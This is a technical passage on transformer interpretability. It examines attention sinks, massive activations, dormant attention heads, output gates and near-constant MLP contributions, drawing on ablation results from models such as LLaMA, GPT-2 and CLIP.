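A start marker has the same value in every text, but models also form sinks at ordinary first words and at punctuation. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the leading explanation for why these tokens have nearly fixed values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They found that a few coordinates of the residual stream have enormous values at particular tokens. They call a coordinate's value a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude in that hidden state.

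In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur in two of the 4,096 coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly after layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Over 100 texts, the largest by magnitude averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second largest averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. The median-sized coordinate averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

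Normalisation explains how two coordinates can determine a whole value. RMSNorm divides the stream vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. With these two averages, that is at least √((2,557² + 1,507²)/4,096), or about 46. The two massive activations become roughly 55 and −32, while a coordinate of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004. First words differ mostly in those small coordinates, so the head receives nearly the same vector for any first word and computes nearly the same key and value from it. Each layer and head has its own matrices, so these nearly constant keys and values differ between heads.

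Both standard deviations are 5.5% of their means, which suggests that the two coordinates rise and fall together. If they do, the divisor changes with them and cancels most of the variation, so the sink would be steadier after normalisation than before it.

Sun and colleagues also found that attention concentrates on the tokens that have massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, this starts at layer 3, just after the massive activations appear. The average scores for these sink tokens are slightly positive, while those between other tokens are mostly negative.

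To see what this attention contributes, they split the attention output at each position k into two sums:

Σ (i in C) pᵢₖ vᵢ + Σ (i not in C) pᵢₖ vᵢ

C is the set of sink tokens, pᵢₖ is the attention from position k to position i, and vᵢ is the value at i. For the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", C contains "Summer" and the first full stop. The sum of pᵢₖvᵢ over C was nearly identical at every position k. Plots for four other prompts at layers 3, 15 and 30 showed that the sum was also very similar between texts within the same layer.

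This is good evidence for a constant part, but it comes from plots of a few short prompts in one model and concerns only the sink part of the output. In the worked example with a weight of 0.5, the sink part is (1, 0) on every input but makes up only 31% of the average squared norm.

Su and colleagues also cite the paper *KVSink*, which computed the average cosine between the sink parts at different tokens for each head of LLaMA2-7B. The values were close to one wherever sinks emerged. But in a text with a single sink, this cosine is always exactly one, because every sink part is a positive multiple of the same value. With two sinks, a high cosine shows that their values point in similar directions or that the head divides its attention between them in a steady ratio. The cosine doesn't show that the total weight on the sinks is steady in either case, so measuring the length of the sink part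 would be more informative.

### Setting massive activations to zero or to their mean

Sun and colleagues tested whether the model depends on massive activations by replacing them at the layer where they first appear. The test resembles the comparison between zero and mean ablation, but it changes a few coordinates of the residual stream instead of a component's output. They measured the effect with perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

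Setting four massive activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their mean values instead left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%. In LLaMA2-13B, zeroing raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729, while using the mean values again left it unchanged. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did not hurt performance.

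The model therefore depends on large values in those coordinates, but not on their variation between texts. It is less clear whether it depends on the vector that heads write when they attend to the sink. Zeroing the massive activations makes normalisation divide by a much smaller number, and the remaining coordinates then determine the token's key and value. This can remove both the fixed value and the key that attracted the attention, and either loss could cause the damage.

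Sun and colleagues held much more of the sink constant in an experiment on vision transformers. Some of these models have register tokens, which are extra trained tokens processed alongside the image patches. They replaced the whole vector at every register, after every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. Accuracy on ImageNet changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four models of different sizes. A register with a fixed vector has a fixed key and value in each head, so these models can work with registers that carry no information about the image. The amount of attention each register receives could still vary. The experiment also didn't test setting the registers to zero, so it doesn't show that the constants are necessary.

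### Giving GPT-2 an explicit sink

Sun and colleagues suggest that models form massive activations because attention needs a bias that the standard design doesn't provide. To test this, they trained GPT-2 with an extra key k′ and value v′ in every head. The head treats them as one more token, although no such token exists in the text. If the extra slot receives the weight p′, the head writes

p′ v′ + (1 − p′) r

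This has the same form as the output of a head with an ordinary sink.

They compared this model with a standard GPT-2 and with one that had a trainable sink token at the start of every text. All three had the same validation score after 50,000 training steps. Massive activations disappeared only in the model with k′ and v′. Most of that model's attention went to the extra slot, even in the first layers, so the sink had moved out of the text. Su and colleagues write in their survey that this change eliminates sinks, but it eliminates only those at real tokens.

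In a simpler variant, Sun and colleagues added a trained vector v′ directly to each head's attention output, without an extra key. By the shared-value algebra, this is the same as adding a value bias. Massive activations still appeared, which suggests that heads don't form sinks only because they lack a constant to write. Massive activations also appeared when the extra slot had a key and value of zero. The released GPT-2 is further evidence, because it has massive activations despite having biases in its attention layers.

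A trained key and value, unlike a value bias, let the head raise p′ on some inputs, which adds more of v′ and reduces the influence of every other token. This control over the weight may matter as much as the constant, though the evidence comes from a small model.

### Which claims held in other models

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the replacement experiments on about 20 models, this time with a start marker before each text. It calculated separate means for massive activations at the first token and at later tokens. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of the models.

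| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

The results supported the claim that massive activations behave like constants. Replacing them with their means had almost no effect in any model, and they were always few and appeared only in a few fixed coordinates.

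Zeroing them destroyed the performance of the Llama and Mistral models but barely affected OPT, GPT-2 or Phi-2, so they are not indispensable in every model. For the latter three, the mean result is also weaker evidence of a bias, because a coordinate the model doesn't need would pass the same test. The Gemma-2 models differ from one another, so a model's name or general design isn't enough to predict whether it needs them.

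Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict how much damage zeroing massive activations would do. It tended to do more damage in models where these activations rose quickly in the first layers, stayed flat and then fell quickly at the end. Gemma-7B was an exception, because its largest value spiked in the last layer but zeroing still did enormous damage.

Some claims about the location and size of massive activations also failed. In Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B, these activations also appeared at words such as "polished" and "cold", and in several Gemma models they grew from layer to layer. Gemma-7B and the two Gemma-2 models had them only when the text began with a start marker. Anyone measuring output consistency in these models should therefore report whether the marker was present, even if they exclude its position from the average.

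The explicit key and value also gave mixed results. Owen and colleagues trained new models and confirmed that k′ and v′ greatly reduce the largest activations in GPT-2. But the modified GPT-2 did worse than the standard version on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, throughout training. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, the largest activation rose slightly, from 1,416 to 1,512, and average accuracy fell from 50.3% to 49.6%. The extra slot attracted attention in layers 3 to 6, but in later layers most of that attention returned to the start marker.

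Owen and colleagues also replaced all the normalisation steps in the Llama model with a function that limits large values. The largest activation fell to 47, well below the threshold for a massive activation. Attention still concentrated on a few tokens, though less strongly. Massive activations followed by normalisation may explain how attention sinks get fixed keys and values in many models, but a model can form sinks without either.

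Neither Sun and colleagues nor Owen and colleagues report the directional consistency of complete head outputs. Their results make near-constant heads plausible, but identifying them still requires recording those outputs.

### What sinks are for

The expression p v_s + (1 − p) r helps separate three accounts of what sinks do for a model. Sun and colleagues propose the implicit-bias account, in which the useful part is p v_s, a constant that the head adds everywhere. This account predicts that the sink value v_s is long enough to matter and that its weight p is fairly steady.

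A second explanation is that sinks let a head do nothing when it finds no relevant token. Su and colleagues trace this idea to *Quantizable Transformers*, a 2023 paper by Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, which found that BERT heads attend strongly to a separator token with a very small value vector. If v_s is close to zero and p is close to one, the head's whole output is small. The survey cites similar findings in Llama and OLMo models. It also reports that sinks do not emerge with sigmoid attention, which supports the view that forcing the weights to add up to one causes them.

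Both accounts can be true of the same head. Suppose the sink's value has length 0.1 and all others have length 1. If the head puts a share p = 0.95 of its attention on the sink, the sink's part of the output has length 0.095 and the rest has length at most 0.05. The head writes very little, but most of what it writes is constant.

*Systematic Outliers*, a study of extreme values in transformers, found that sinks disappear when the model has an explicit scaling factor that depends on the context. This suggests that heads use the sink to control how strongly they write, raising p when the other tokens matter less. The length of p v_s would then vary with the input, even if its direction did not. This result fits the implicit-bias account poorly, although Su and colleagues also count the study as support for it.

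The third account is that sinks limit the mixing of tokens. Attention repeatedly averages information across positions, and over many layers this could make the vectors at different tokens too similar. A sink reduces the mixing because only the fraction 1 − p of each head's attention goes to other tokens. In the worked example, changing r from (0, 3) to (0, −3) moves the output by 6 without a sink, but by only 0.3 if p = 0.95. This reduction doesn't depend on the length of v_s, so under this account the head may or may not write a sizeable constant.

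As evidence, the survey reports that changing the second token affects the other tokens less when the input has a start marker. This fits the account, but removing the marker may have other effects. Owen and colleagues found that all the Gemma models they tested predicted text worse without it, so part of the difference could come from giving a model an unfamiliar kind of input.

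## Heads that write almost nothing

Directional consistency, R, ignores the length of a head's output, so a head can score close to 1 while adding almost nothing to the residual stream. Suppose two heads have identical attention maps, with 99.9% of their attention on a sink. In both heads, the other tokens' projected values average (0, 3) on half the inputs and (0, −3) on the other half. The first head's sink has a projected value of (20, 0), so the head writes (19.98, ±0.003). The second head's sink has a projected value of (0.02, 0), so the head writes (0.01998, ±0.003). R is almost exactly 1 for the first head and 0.99 for the second, but the first writes about a thousand times as much. Removing the first could ruin the model, while removing the second would probably change nothing.

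### Measuring weighted vectors

Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 that many BERT heads attend heavily to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, although changing this attention hardly affected the model's predictions. They suggested that these heads were doing nothing, which they called a no-op. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues pointed out that attention weights alone can't confirm this, because a token's contribution to the output is its weight times its projected value, aᵢⱼvⱼ. They proposed measuring the length of that product, aᵢⱼ|vⱼ|.

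The lengths |vⱼ| vary enough to affect how much each token contributes. Over 992 Wikipedia passages, their standard deviation within a head averaged 22% of their mean. In the head with the greatest relative spread, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so one token could contribute thirteen times as much as another that received equal attention.

The separator, the start token and punctuation seemed to dominate many layers when measured by attention weight, but their contributions were generally small when measured by weighted length. The more attention the separator received, the shorter its value tended to be (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Common words also have short values in BERT. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with its value length but only 0.06 with its attention weight.

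These lengths include BERT's value bias. The separator's value can be short only if the rest of that value nearly cancels the bias. A head with a large value bias can therefore still write almost nothing by attending to a token that cancels it.

Adding up the weighted lengths gives an upper limit on the length of the head's output, as *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, points out:

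|Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ| ≤ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ |vⱼ|

If a head puts 95% of its attention on a sink whose value has length 0.01, and no other value is longer than 1, the output can't be longer than about 0.06. A high limit is less informative, because long vectors can cancel and leave a short output. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that value lengths vary little among the ordinary tokens within a head, but the first token has to be modelled separately. So the attention weight on the sink is a fair guide to how much the head writes, provided one has checked the sink's own value.

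The simplest approach is to measure a head's output directly. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) defines a head's contribution as the average length of its output vector over all tokens in a text, measured before the output projection.

### Why the first token's value shrinks

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) call a head active at a token if it adds a lot to the residual stream there, and dormant if it adds very little. To find out how dormancy develops, they trained a model with one attention head and one MLP layer on strings of characters. Each string begins with a start marker. The next character usually depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. But after a trigger ("t", "e" or a space), the next character repeats the one before the trigger.

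The trained head attends to the preceding character at triggers. Elsewhere it attends mostly to the start marker, which has the shortest value vector. When Guo and colleagues set the head's output to zero, the model did worse than random guessing after triggers, but its other predictions didn't change. So the head is active at the three trigger characters and dormant at the other 61.

They then analysed a simplified version in which the head's output adds directly to the logits. At an ordinary character, the head writes the familiar sum

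p β + (1 − p) r

where p is the weight on the start marker, β is the marker's value and r is the average value of the other tokens. The MLP layer already predicts these characters correctly, so the head does harm whenever it changes the predictions. The loss is lowest when

β = c·**1** − ((1 − p)/p) r

where **1** is a vector of ones and c can be any number. Substituting this into the sum leaves p·c·**1**, which raises every logit by the same amount, and softmax ignores such a shift. The best dormant head in this model therefore writes a vector with a fixed direction and no effect on the predictions.

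Training can approach this state in two ways. If the marker's value is harmless, attending to it more reduces the harm from r, so training raises the marker's attention score. If the marker already receives most of the attention, any harmful part of its value matters more, so training removes that part. Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement, and they proved each half separately by holding either the score or the value fixed. With the value fixed, the score grows like half the logarithm of training time. With the score fixed very high, a randomly initialised value shrinks to about 1/√V of its starting length, where V is the number of tokens. For 64 characters that is an eighth, so the theory predicts a short, nonzero vector with equal coordinates.

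The theory doesn't fully explain why p becomes large because, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, an optimal β exists for any p. Their derivation assumes that r is constant, whereas in real text it varies. A single β can't cancel every r, but a p close to 1 works for all of them, which is probably why training favours strong sinks.

They tested the account by replacing softmax with ReLU, which lets all of a head's attention weights be zero. The small model still learned the task, but it didn't form a sink or shrink the marker's value. In OLMo-7B, an open language model with published training checkpoints, the sink tokens in layer 24 soon received at least 90% of the attention on average, and their values shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This agrees with the theory, but the evidence comes from one prompt of two short sentences, and the plotted value lengths are averages over the layer's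 heads.

### Dormant on prose, active on code

A pretrained head can be dormant on one kind of text and active on another. Guo and colleagues found a clear example in head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2-7B. On Wikipedia articles, this head attends mostly to the first token, and setting its output to zero barely changes the loss. On code from GitHub, it attends to other tokens, and zeroing its output makes the model's predictions much worse.

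On Wikipedia alone, this head's output would have a small norm. Its directional consistency could be high or low, depending on whether that output comes mainly from the sink.

It is uncertain how many heads switch like this. Guo and colleagues report that many do, though often under conditions that are harder to interpret. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, measured the average share of attention each head gives to tokens other than the sink. In a two-billion-parameter model they trained themselves, the same few heads had high shares on every dataset, which suggests that many heads are dormant nearly everywhere. The two findings are compatible if most heads keep one role and a minority switch.

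### Counting inactive heads

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared different ways of finding heads that a model can do without on a given input. They used six scores:

| Score | The head counts as inactive if |
|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | It is above a threshold |
| Average entropy of the attention weights | It is below a threshold, so a few tokens get most of the attention |
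| Length of the first token's value | It is below a threshold |
| Average length of all values | It is below a threshold |
| Length of the output at the last token | It is below a threshold |
| Average length of the output | It is below a threshold |

Dividing each score by its average over the heads in the same layer gives six more scores, which adjust for differences in typical length between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, a value vector of length 1.0 can be the longest in the first layer and the shortest in the last.

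To set the thresholds, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran prompts from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and recorded each score's distribution over heads and prompts. They placed thresholds at every fifth percentile from 0 to 30, so that each score would select at most about 30% of the heads. For attention to the first token, they counted percentiles from the top.

They then ran the models on the test questions. During each run, the program computed each head's score and compared it with the threshold. If the head counted as inactive, the program replaced its output with zero before the output projection. This selection is repeated for each prompt, so a head can count as inactive on one question but not the next. The reported percentage is the average over prompts.

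The next table gives the largest share of heads that they could zero while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original model's.

| Model | By attention to the first token | By the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.01% | 10.97% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25% | 7.54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

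In Llama-3.1-8B, this is about 175 of the 1,024 heads per question. Attention to the first token missed more than 7% of all heads on average. Average output length relative to the layer was the best score in eight of the 14 models. On two tests of everyday reasoning, the shares were 21.4% for PIQA and 14.5% for WinoGrande, compared with 10.0% and 6.9% for first-token attention.

The comparison favours the new scores somewhat, because the right-hand column shows the best of eleven scores for each model, chosen on the same questions used to report the result. But relative output length also did well on its own. In the three models where Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report it separately, it identified 8.6% of heads on average, against 2.6% for first-token attention. Measuring the length after the output projection gave 8.3%.

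Part of the gap arises because the first token isn't always the sink. OLMo-2 models tend to use two sink tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token. Selecting 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on MMLU required a first-token attention threshold of just 0.077, and a head that gives the first token 8% of its attention is hardly using it as a sink. The entropy score can detect a sink at any position, but it wasn't the best score for any model on any of the three tests, so attention weights aren't sufficient even when the sink's position is known.

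Heads can also count as "inactive" when their outputs are well above zero. In the same model, the threshold on relative output length that selected 15% of the heads was 0.457, so a head could write almost half as much as the average head in its layer and still count as inactive. The model answers equally well without these heads, but that doesn't show that their outputs are close to zero. Because the score averages over tokens, a head that writes a long vector at one token in a thousand can also count as inactive.

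*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found more support for using first-token attention to identify heads that matter little. It removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and removing those with the most attention on the first token consistently had little effect on MMLU. This is a much weaker test than removing dozens of heads at once, because the other heads can compensate and small losses don't add up.

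### Why zeroing misses large constants

The zeroing test finds heads whose whole output the model doesn't need, so it misses heads that write a large constant needed by later layers. Scores based on output length rank such a head among the most active. A test based on attention to the first token could select it as inactive, but zeroing it would lower accuracy.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that zeroing heads with strong first-token attention damages the model, and they conclude that these heads' attention may look dormant while their outputs are not dormant. This is reasonable if it refers to the size of the outputs, but the damage could also come from removing a constant output. Mean ablation would reveal whether it does.

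The 12% figure can't be used to estimate how many heads are near-constant, because it leaves out heads with large constant outputs that the model needs and can include heads whose small outputs point in a different direction for each input.

An experiment by Fu and colleagues bears on how common large constants from the first token are. They set the first token's value to zero but did not change its key, so heads could still attend to the token but received nothing from it. Performance hardly changed. Zeroing massive activations destroyed the performance of several Llama models, but that changes the sink's key as well as its value. Together, these results suggest that the models need a token to attend to more than they need its value vector. This is evidence against the implicit-bias account for first-token sinks, but not for sinks at full stops or other tokens, because the experiment did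 not zero their values.

### Output gates

An ordinary head can reduce its output only by attending to a token with a short value. An output gate gives it a direct way. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply a head's result by a number between 0 and 1:

g = σ(x · w), and the head writes g Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ

Here x is the normalised stream vector at the current position, w is a trained vector and σ is the sigmoid function. When g is close to 0, the head writes almost nothing, regardless of which positions it attends to.

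In a model with 15 billion parameters, one gate per head lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.792 while adding only 1.6 million parameters. A separate gate for each coordinate of each head's internal vector lowered it to 5.761. Gating also largely removed the sinks, cutting the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. This supports the idea that heads use sinks to control how much they write.

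A single gate per head changes only the length of the head's output, so R is the same before and after gating, though the norm and the constant share can change a great deal. Gates on separate coordinates can also change the output's direction, and therefore R.

*Gated Sparse Attention* (2026), which combines gates with a method that attends to only some of the tokens, reports an average gate value of about 0.11. The largest activations fell from over 1,000 to under 90. Training can make the values nine times as long to compensate for the gates, so heads don't necessarily write a ninth of what they would otherwise. The average also doesn't show how much a gate varies across tokens. It could come from a gate that is always 0.11, which only rescales the head, or from one that is 1 on 11% of tokens and 0 on the rest, which makes the head dormant most of the time.

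### Learned sink terms

GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI, instead gives each head a trained number s₀ that competes for attention as if it were one more token's score:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₀) + Σₖ exp(sₖ))

No value goes with s₀, so whatever attention it takes adds nothing to the output, and the weights on the real tokens sum to less than one. Fu and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a gate. The weights on the real tokens add up to

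1 − p = σ(ℓ − s₀), where ℓ = log Σₖ exp(sₖ)

If ℓ is 2 and s₀ is 5, the sum is σ(−3), or about 0.05. The head then writes about 5% of what it would with ordinary softmax. It writes more when some token matches its query well, because that raises ℓ. An ordinary sink with a near-zero value works the same way, with the sink's score in place of s₀.

Models with a learned sink term can still use the first token as a sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that GPT-OSS-20B does this, particularly in its middle layers. The paper hypothesizes that a sink term without a value can't supply a constant, so the model continues to get one from the first token. Measuring the length of the first token's value vector in those heads would test this, since a near-zero vector couldn't supply much of a constant. Fu and colleagues' plots of models with learned sinks or gates show no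 concentration of attention on the first token, but they note that it can still receive a lot of attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has a learned sink term.

To compare head activity across designs, Fu and colleagues score each head by its average gate, using 1 − p where the gate is implicit. In Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, which uses explicit gates, some heads had consistently high scores while many had very low ones. A head with a low score has its result strongly scaled down, but its output could still be sizeable if its value vectors are long. A dormant head can also score high if its attention goes to a sink that the score doesn't count. They suggest finding such sinks by looking for tokens that receive high attention and have short value vectors.

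Models don't seem to need this many quiet heads. Fu and colleagues trained models of three sizes with each of the three designs, adding a penalty for uneven gates within a layer. The penalty raised average benchmark accuracy in all nine cases, by 0.15 to 1.40 percentage points.

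## Constant outputs from MLP layers and neurons, and their effects downstream

Directional consistency (R) is nearly useless for a single MLP neuron because the neuron always writes along the same line. Its output is n(x)·w, where training fixes the vector w, and the activation n(x) depends on the input.

### One neuron and a whole layer

If the activation is positive on a fraction q of inputs and negative on the others, the unit vectors partly cancel and

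R = |2q − 1|

A ReLU neuron replaces negative values with zero, so its R is 1 on any set of inputs where it writes something. GELU, the smoother function that GPT-2 uses, allows slightly negative activations, down to about −0.17. Suppose a GELU neuron has an activation of −0.1 on 90% of inputs and 5 on the other 10%. Its R is 0.8 and its average unit vector points along −w, both because of tiny outputs that probably don't matter. But its mean activation is 0.41, so its mean output points along +w.

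In gated MLPs, which Llama and Qwen models use, the activation is the product of two numbers. It can be large with either sign, so R can take any value from 0 to 1.

The constant share is more useful. The length of w cancels, which leaves

S = 1 / (1 + (s/m)²)

where m is the mean of the activation and s its standard deviation. In the GELU example S is only 0.07. For a constant share of 0.9, the standard deviation has to be a third of the mean. Multiplying m and s by the length of w shows how much the neuron writes and how much that varies, so that neurons with different output vectors can be compared.

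An MLP layer adds up thousands of such products, so its output can point in many directions. If one ReLU neuron writes (1, 0) on half the inputs and another writes (0, 1) on the other half, each neuron has an R of 1, but the layer's R is 0.71. Directional consistency is therefore informative for a layer, though not for its individual neurons. Some models also add a trained bias to the sum, which gives the layer's output an explicit constant part.

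### Replacing the MLP contributions in CLIP with their means

The best-known evidence for near-constant MLP layers comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with text by turning each into a vector. It classifies an image by picking the class whose description, such as "An image of a Chihuahua", has the vector with the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. The image encoder is a vision transformer with an extra trained token, the class token, whose final state becomes the image's vector.

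Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the fact that the residual stream is a sum. Leaving normalisation aside, the image's vector is

P z + Σₗ P aₗ + Σₗ P mₗ

Here z is the initial class token, aₗ and mₗ are the outputs of attention layer l and MLP layer l at the class token, and P is a matrix that maps the stream into CLIP's shared image-text space. Each term is a direct contribution, meaning the part of a layer's effect that doesn't pass through later layers.

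They replaced all the MLP terms at once with their averages over ImageNet's validation images and measured accuracy on the same images. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, repeated the test on four vision transformers but averaged over each batch of images instead. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Test | Intact | MLP terms at their mean | All attention terms at their mean |
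|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 2023 | 70.22 | 67.04 | – |
| ViT-L/14 | 2023 | 75.25 | 74.12 | – |
| ViT-H/14 | 2023 | 77.95 | 76.30 | – |
| ViT-B/32 | 2025 | 65.63 | 64.52 | 0.18 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2025 | 68.58 | 67.73 | 0.13 |
| ViT-L/14 | 2025 | 74.01 | 73.22 | 0.05 |
| ViT-H/14 | 2025 | 76.40 | 75.36 | 0.03 |

Removing the variation in the MLP terms reduced accuracy by 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points in the 2023 test and by 0.8 to 1.1 in the 2025 test. Removing the variation in all the attention terms reduced accuracy to roughly chance, which is 0.1% for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The 2023 test replaced the attention terms cumulatively, starting from the first layer. Accuracy barely changed until the replacement reached the last four layers, and then it fell sharply.

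The 2025 test is only partly independent evidence. Both tests used OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned images, and three of the four 2025 models had the same designs as models tested in 2023. It's unclear why the loss for ViT-B/16 was 3.2 points in one test and 0.85 in the other. Averages over small batches could retain some information about the images, but then accuracy would probably not have fallen to chance when the attention terms were replaced.

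Some of the small loss may come from the normalisation before P rather than from variation in the MLP outputs. Peng and colleagues also report that replacing the initial class token with its mean lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 points, even though that token is the same for every image. The normalisation is a likely reason, because both tests include its divisor in each term. The divisor differs between images, so even a fixed vector makes a contribution of varying length.

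### Why the MLP outputs can still vary

These tests show that CLIP can classify ImageNet images well when the MLP layers contribute only a constant directly to the image's vector. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) described the direct contributions of CLIP's MLP layers as "close to constants", which is a stronger claim than the accuracies support.

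Replacing the MLP terms with their mean can leave accuracy unchanged even if those terms vary, because accuracy depends only on which class scores highest. Suppose the attention terms put the correct class 10 points ahead of every other class, and the MLP terms add 3 points to that lead on half the images and subtract 3 on the rest. The MLP terms then have a mean of zero and no constant part, but replacing them with their mean changes no prediction. The variation could also lie in directions that P removes, or the variations of different MLP layers could cancel in the sum. Recording the MLP outputs at the class token and computing their constant share would show whether they are nearly constant there.

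The tests also leave out most of what the MLP layers write. An MLP layer writes at every image patch as well as at the class token, but only the class token's final state reaches P, so the outputs at the patches have no direct contribution to replace. Later attention layers carry information from those outputs to the class token. Early attention layers pass the same test as the MLP layers, and they presumably gather a lot of information about the image for later layers to use.

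Gandelsman and colleagues measured this indirect route in the same 2024 paper. A neuron's second-order effect is what later attention heads carry from it to the image's vector:

φ(I) = Σₕ Σᵢ pᵢ(I) aᵢʰ(I) · (P Wₕ w)

The sums run over all later heads h and all positions i. For image I, pᵢ is the neuron's activation at position i, and aᵢʰ is head h's attention weight from the class token to that position. Wₕ is the head's combined value and output matrix. The vector in the bracket doesn't depend on the image, so each head writes a fixed vector, and the image determines only its scale.

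Replacing the second-order effects of all the neurons in layer 9 of a ViT-B/32 with their means over about 5,000 images reduced accuracy to 29.6%. This could not happen if each neuron's activation were the same number p at every position of every image. The attention weights in a head add up to one, so Σᵢ p aᵢʰ would equal p, the second-order effect would be constant too, and replacing it with its mean would change nothing.

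An activation that was constant at each position but differed between positions could still produce a varying second-order effect, because the attention weights change from image to image. Gandelsman and colleagues also ran an ordinary mean ablation of layer 9, setting every neuron to its own mean for each position, and accuracy was 52.3%. The intact ViT-B/32 in Peng and colleagues' test scored 65.63%. That model had different training data, but the comparison suggests that mean ablation of this one layer lowers accuracy by around ten points. If the layer's output were constant at each position, the ablation would not change accuracy. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the gap between 52.3% and 29.6% to self-repair, since later layers can respond to the ablation but not to a change in the second-order effects alone.

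A given neuron's second-order effect is also significant on fewer than 2% of images. Replacing the effect with its mean on all the other images hardly changed accuracy, while replacing it on the 100 images where it was largest lowered accuracy considerably. A neuron like this would look almost constant in a small sample, because most such samples would include few of the images where its effect is significant.

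A neuron's effect can be approximated by a line even after it passes through several attention heads. Gandelsman and colleagues wrote this effect as x(I)·r + b, where r is a fixed direction, x(I) is a coefficient that depends on the image, and b is a constant vector. Using this approximation for every neuron in a layer barely changed accuracy. In layer 9, a single direction explained 48.2% of the variance in these second-order effects, so the roughly half that it misses matters little for classification.

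### Shifting the default predictions

A constant output can shift the model's default predictions, change the scale of normalisation, move later units across their thresholds, or cancel another constant. Experiments with constant vectors directly support the effect on default predictions. The evidence for the effect on normalisation is also direct, but it comes from outputs whose length varies. A mathematical derivation supports the threshold effect. Cancellation is only a possibility on the evidence below.

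To see how a constant shifts the defaults, suppose it adds a fixed number to each token's logit. Let fᵢ be the frequency of token i in ordinary text, and let the constant add c·log fᵢ. The probability of token i is then proportional to

exp(logitᵢ) × fᵢᶜ

With c = 0.5, if one token is 100 times as common as another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by ten. This factor can determine the prediction when the prompt provides little information about the next token, but it has little effect when one logit is much larger than the others.

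Kobayashi and colleagues found direct evidence of this in BERT and GPT-2, where biases in the prediction step help the predictions match word frequencies. Gröger and colleagues showed a broader effect in 2026 with shift adapters, which add one trained vector per layer to the residual stream on every input. They trained the adapters to make models answer in French, as a pirate, as a grumpy critic or in bullet points. Across 18 models, the adapters scored 0.45 on average on a scale where 0 usually means no closer to the desired answers than the unmodified model. The best of three methods that extract a vector from the model's activations without training scored 0.20.

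A constant vector can therefore change a model's default behavior. But these vectors were trained to do that, and each adapter acts in every layer, so an ordinary component's constant output might have a much smaller effect.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that act on the same frequency direction in Pythia-410M. They set a last-layer neuron to its mean activation and measured how much the loss changed, then repeated this while keeping the logits' component along the log-frequency direction at its original value. For five selected neurons, the loss changed substantially less the second time, so much of their effect passes through that direction.

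These token frequency neurons are not constant, though. All the measured effects come from changes in their activation, so the experiment doesn't measure what their constant part does.

### Changing the scale of normalisation

A vector can change the predictions even if the unembedding matrix maps it to zero, because it lengthens the residual stream and so increases the divisor in the final normalisation. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 30 and a component adds a perpendicular vector of length 40. The total length is √(30² + 40²) = 50, so normalisation shrinks the logits from the rest of the stream to 30/50, or 60%, of their former size. A gap of 2 between the logits of two competing tokens becomes 1.2, and the more likely token's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.77, though the ranking stays the same.

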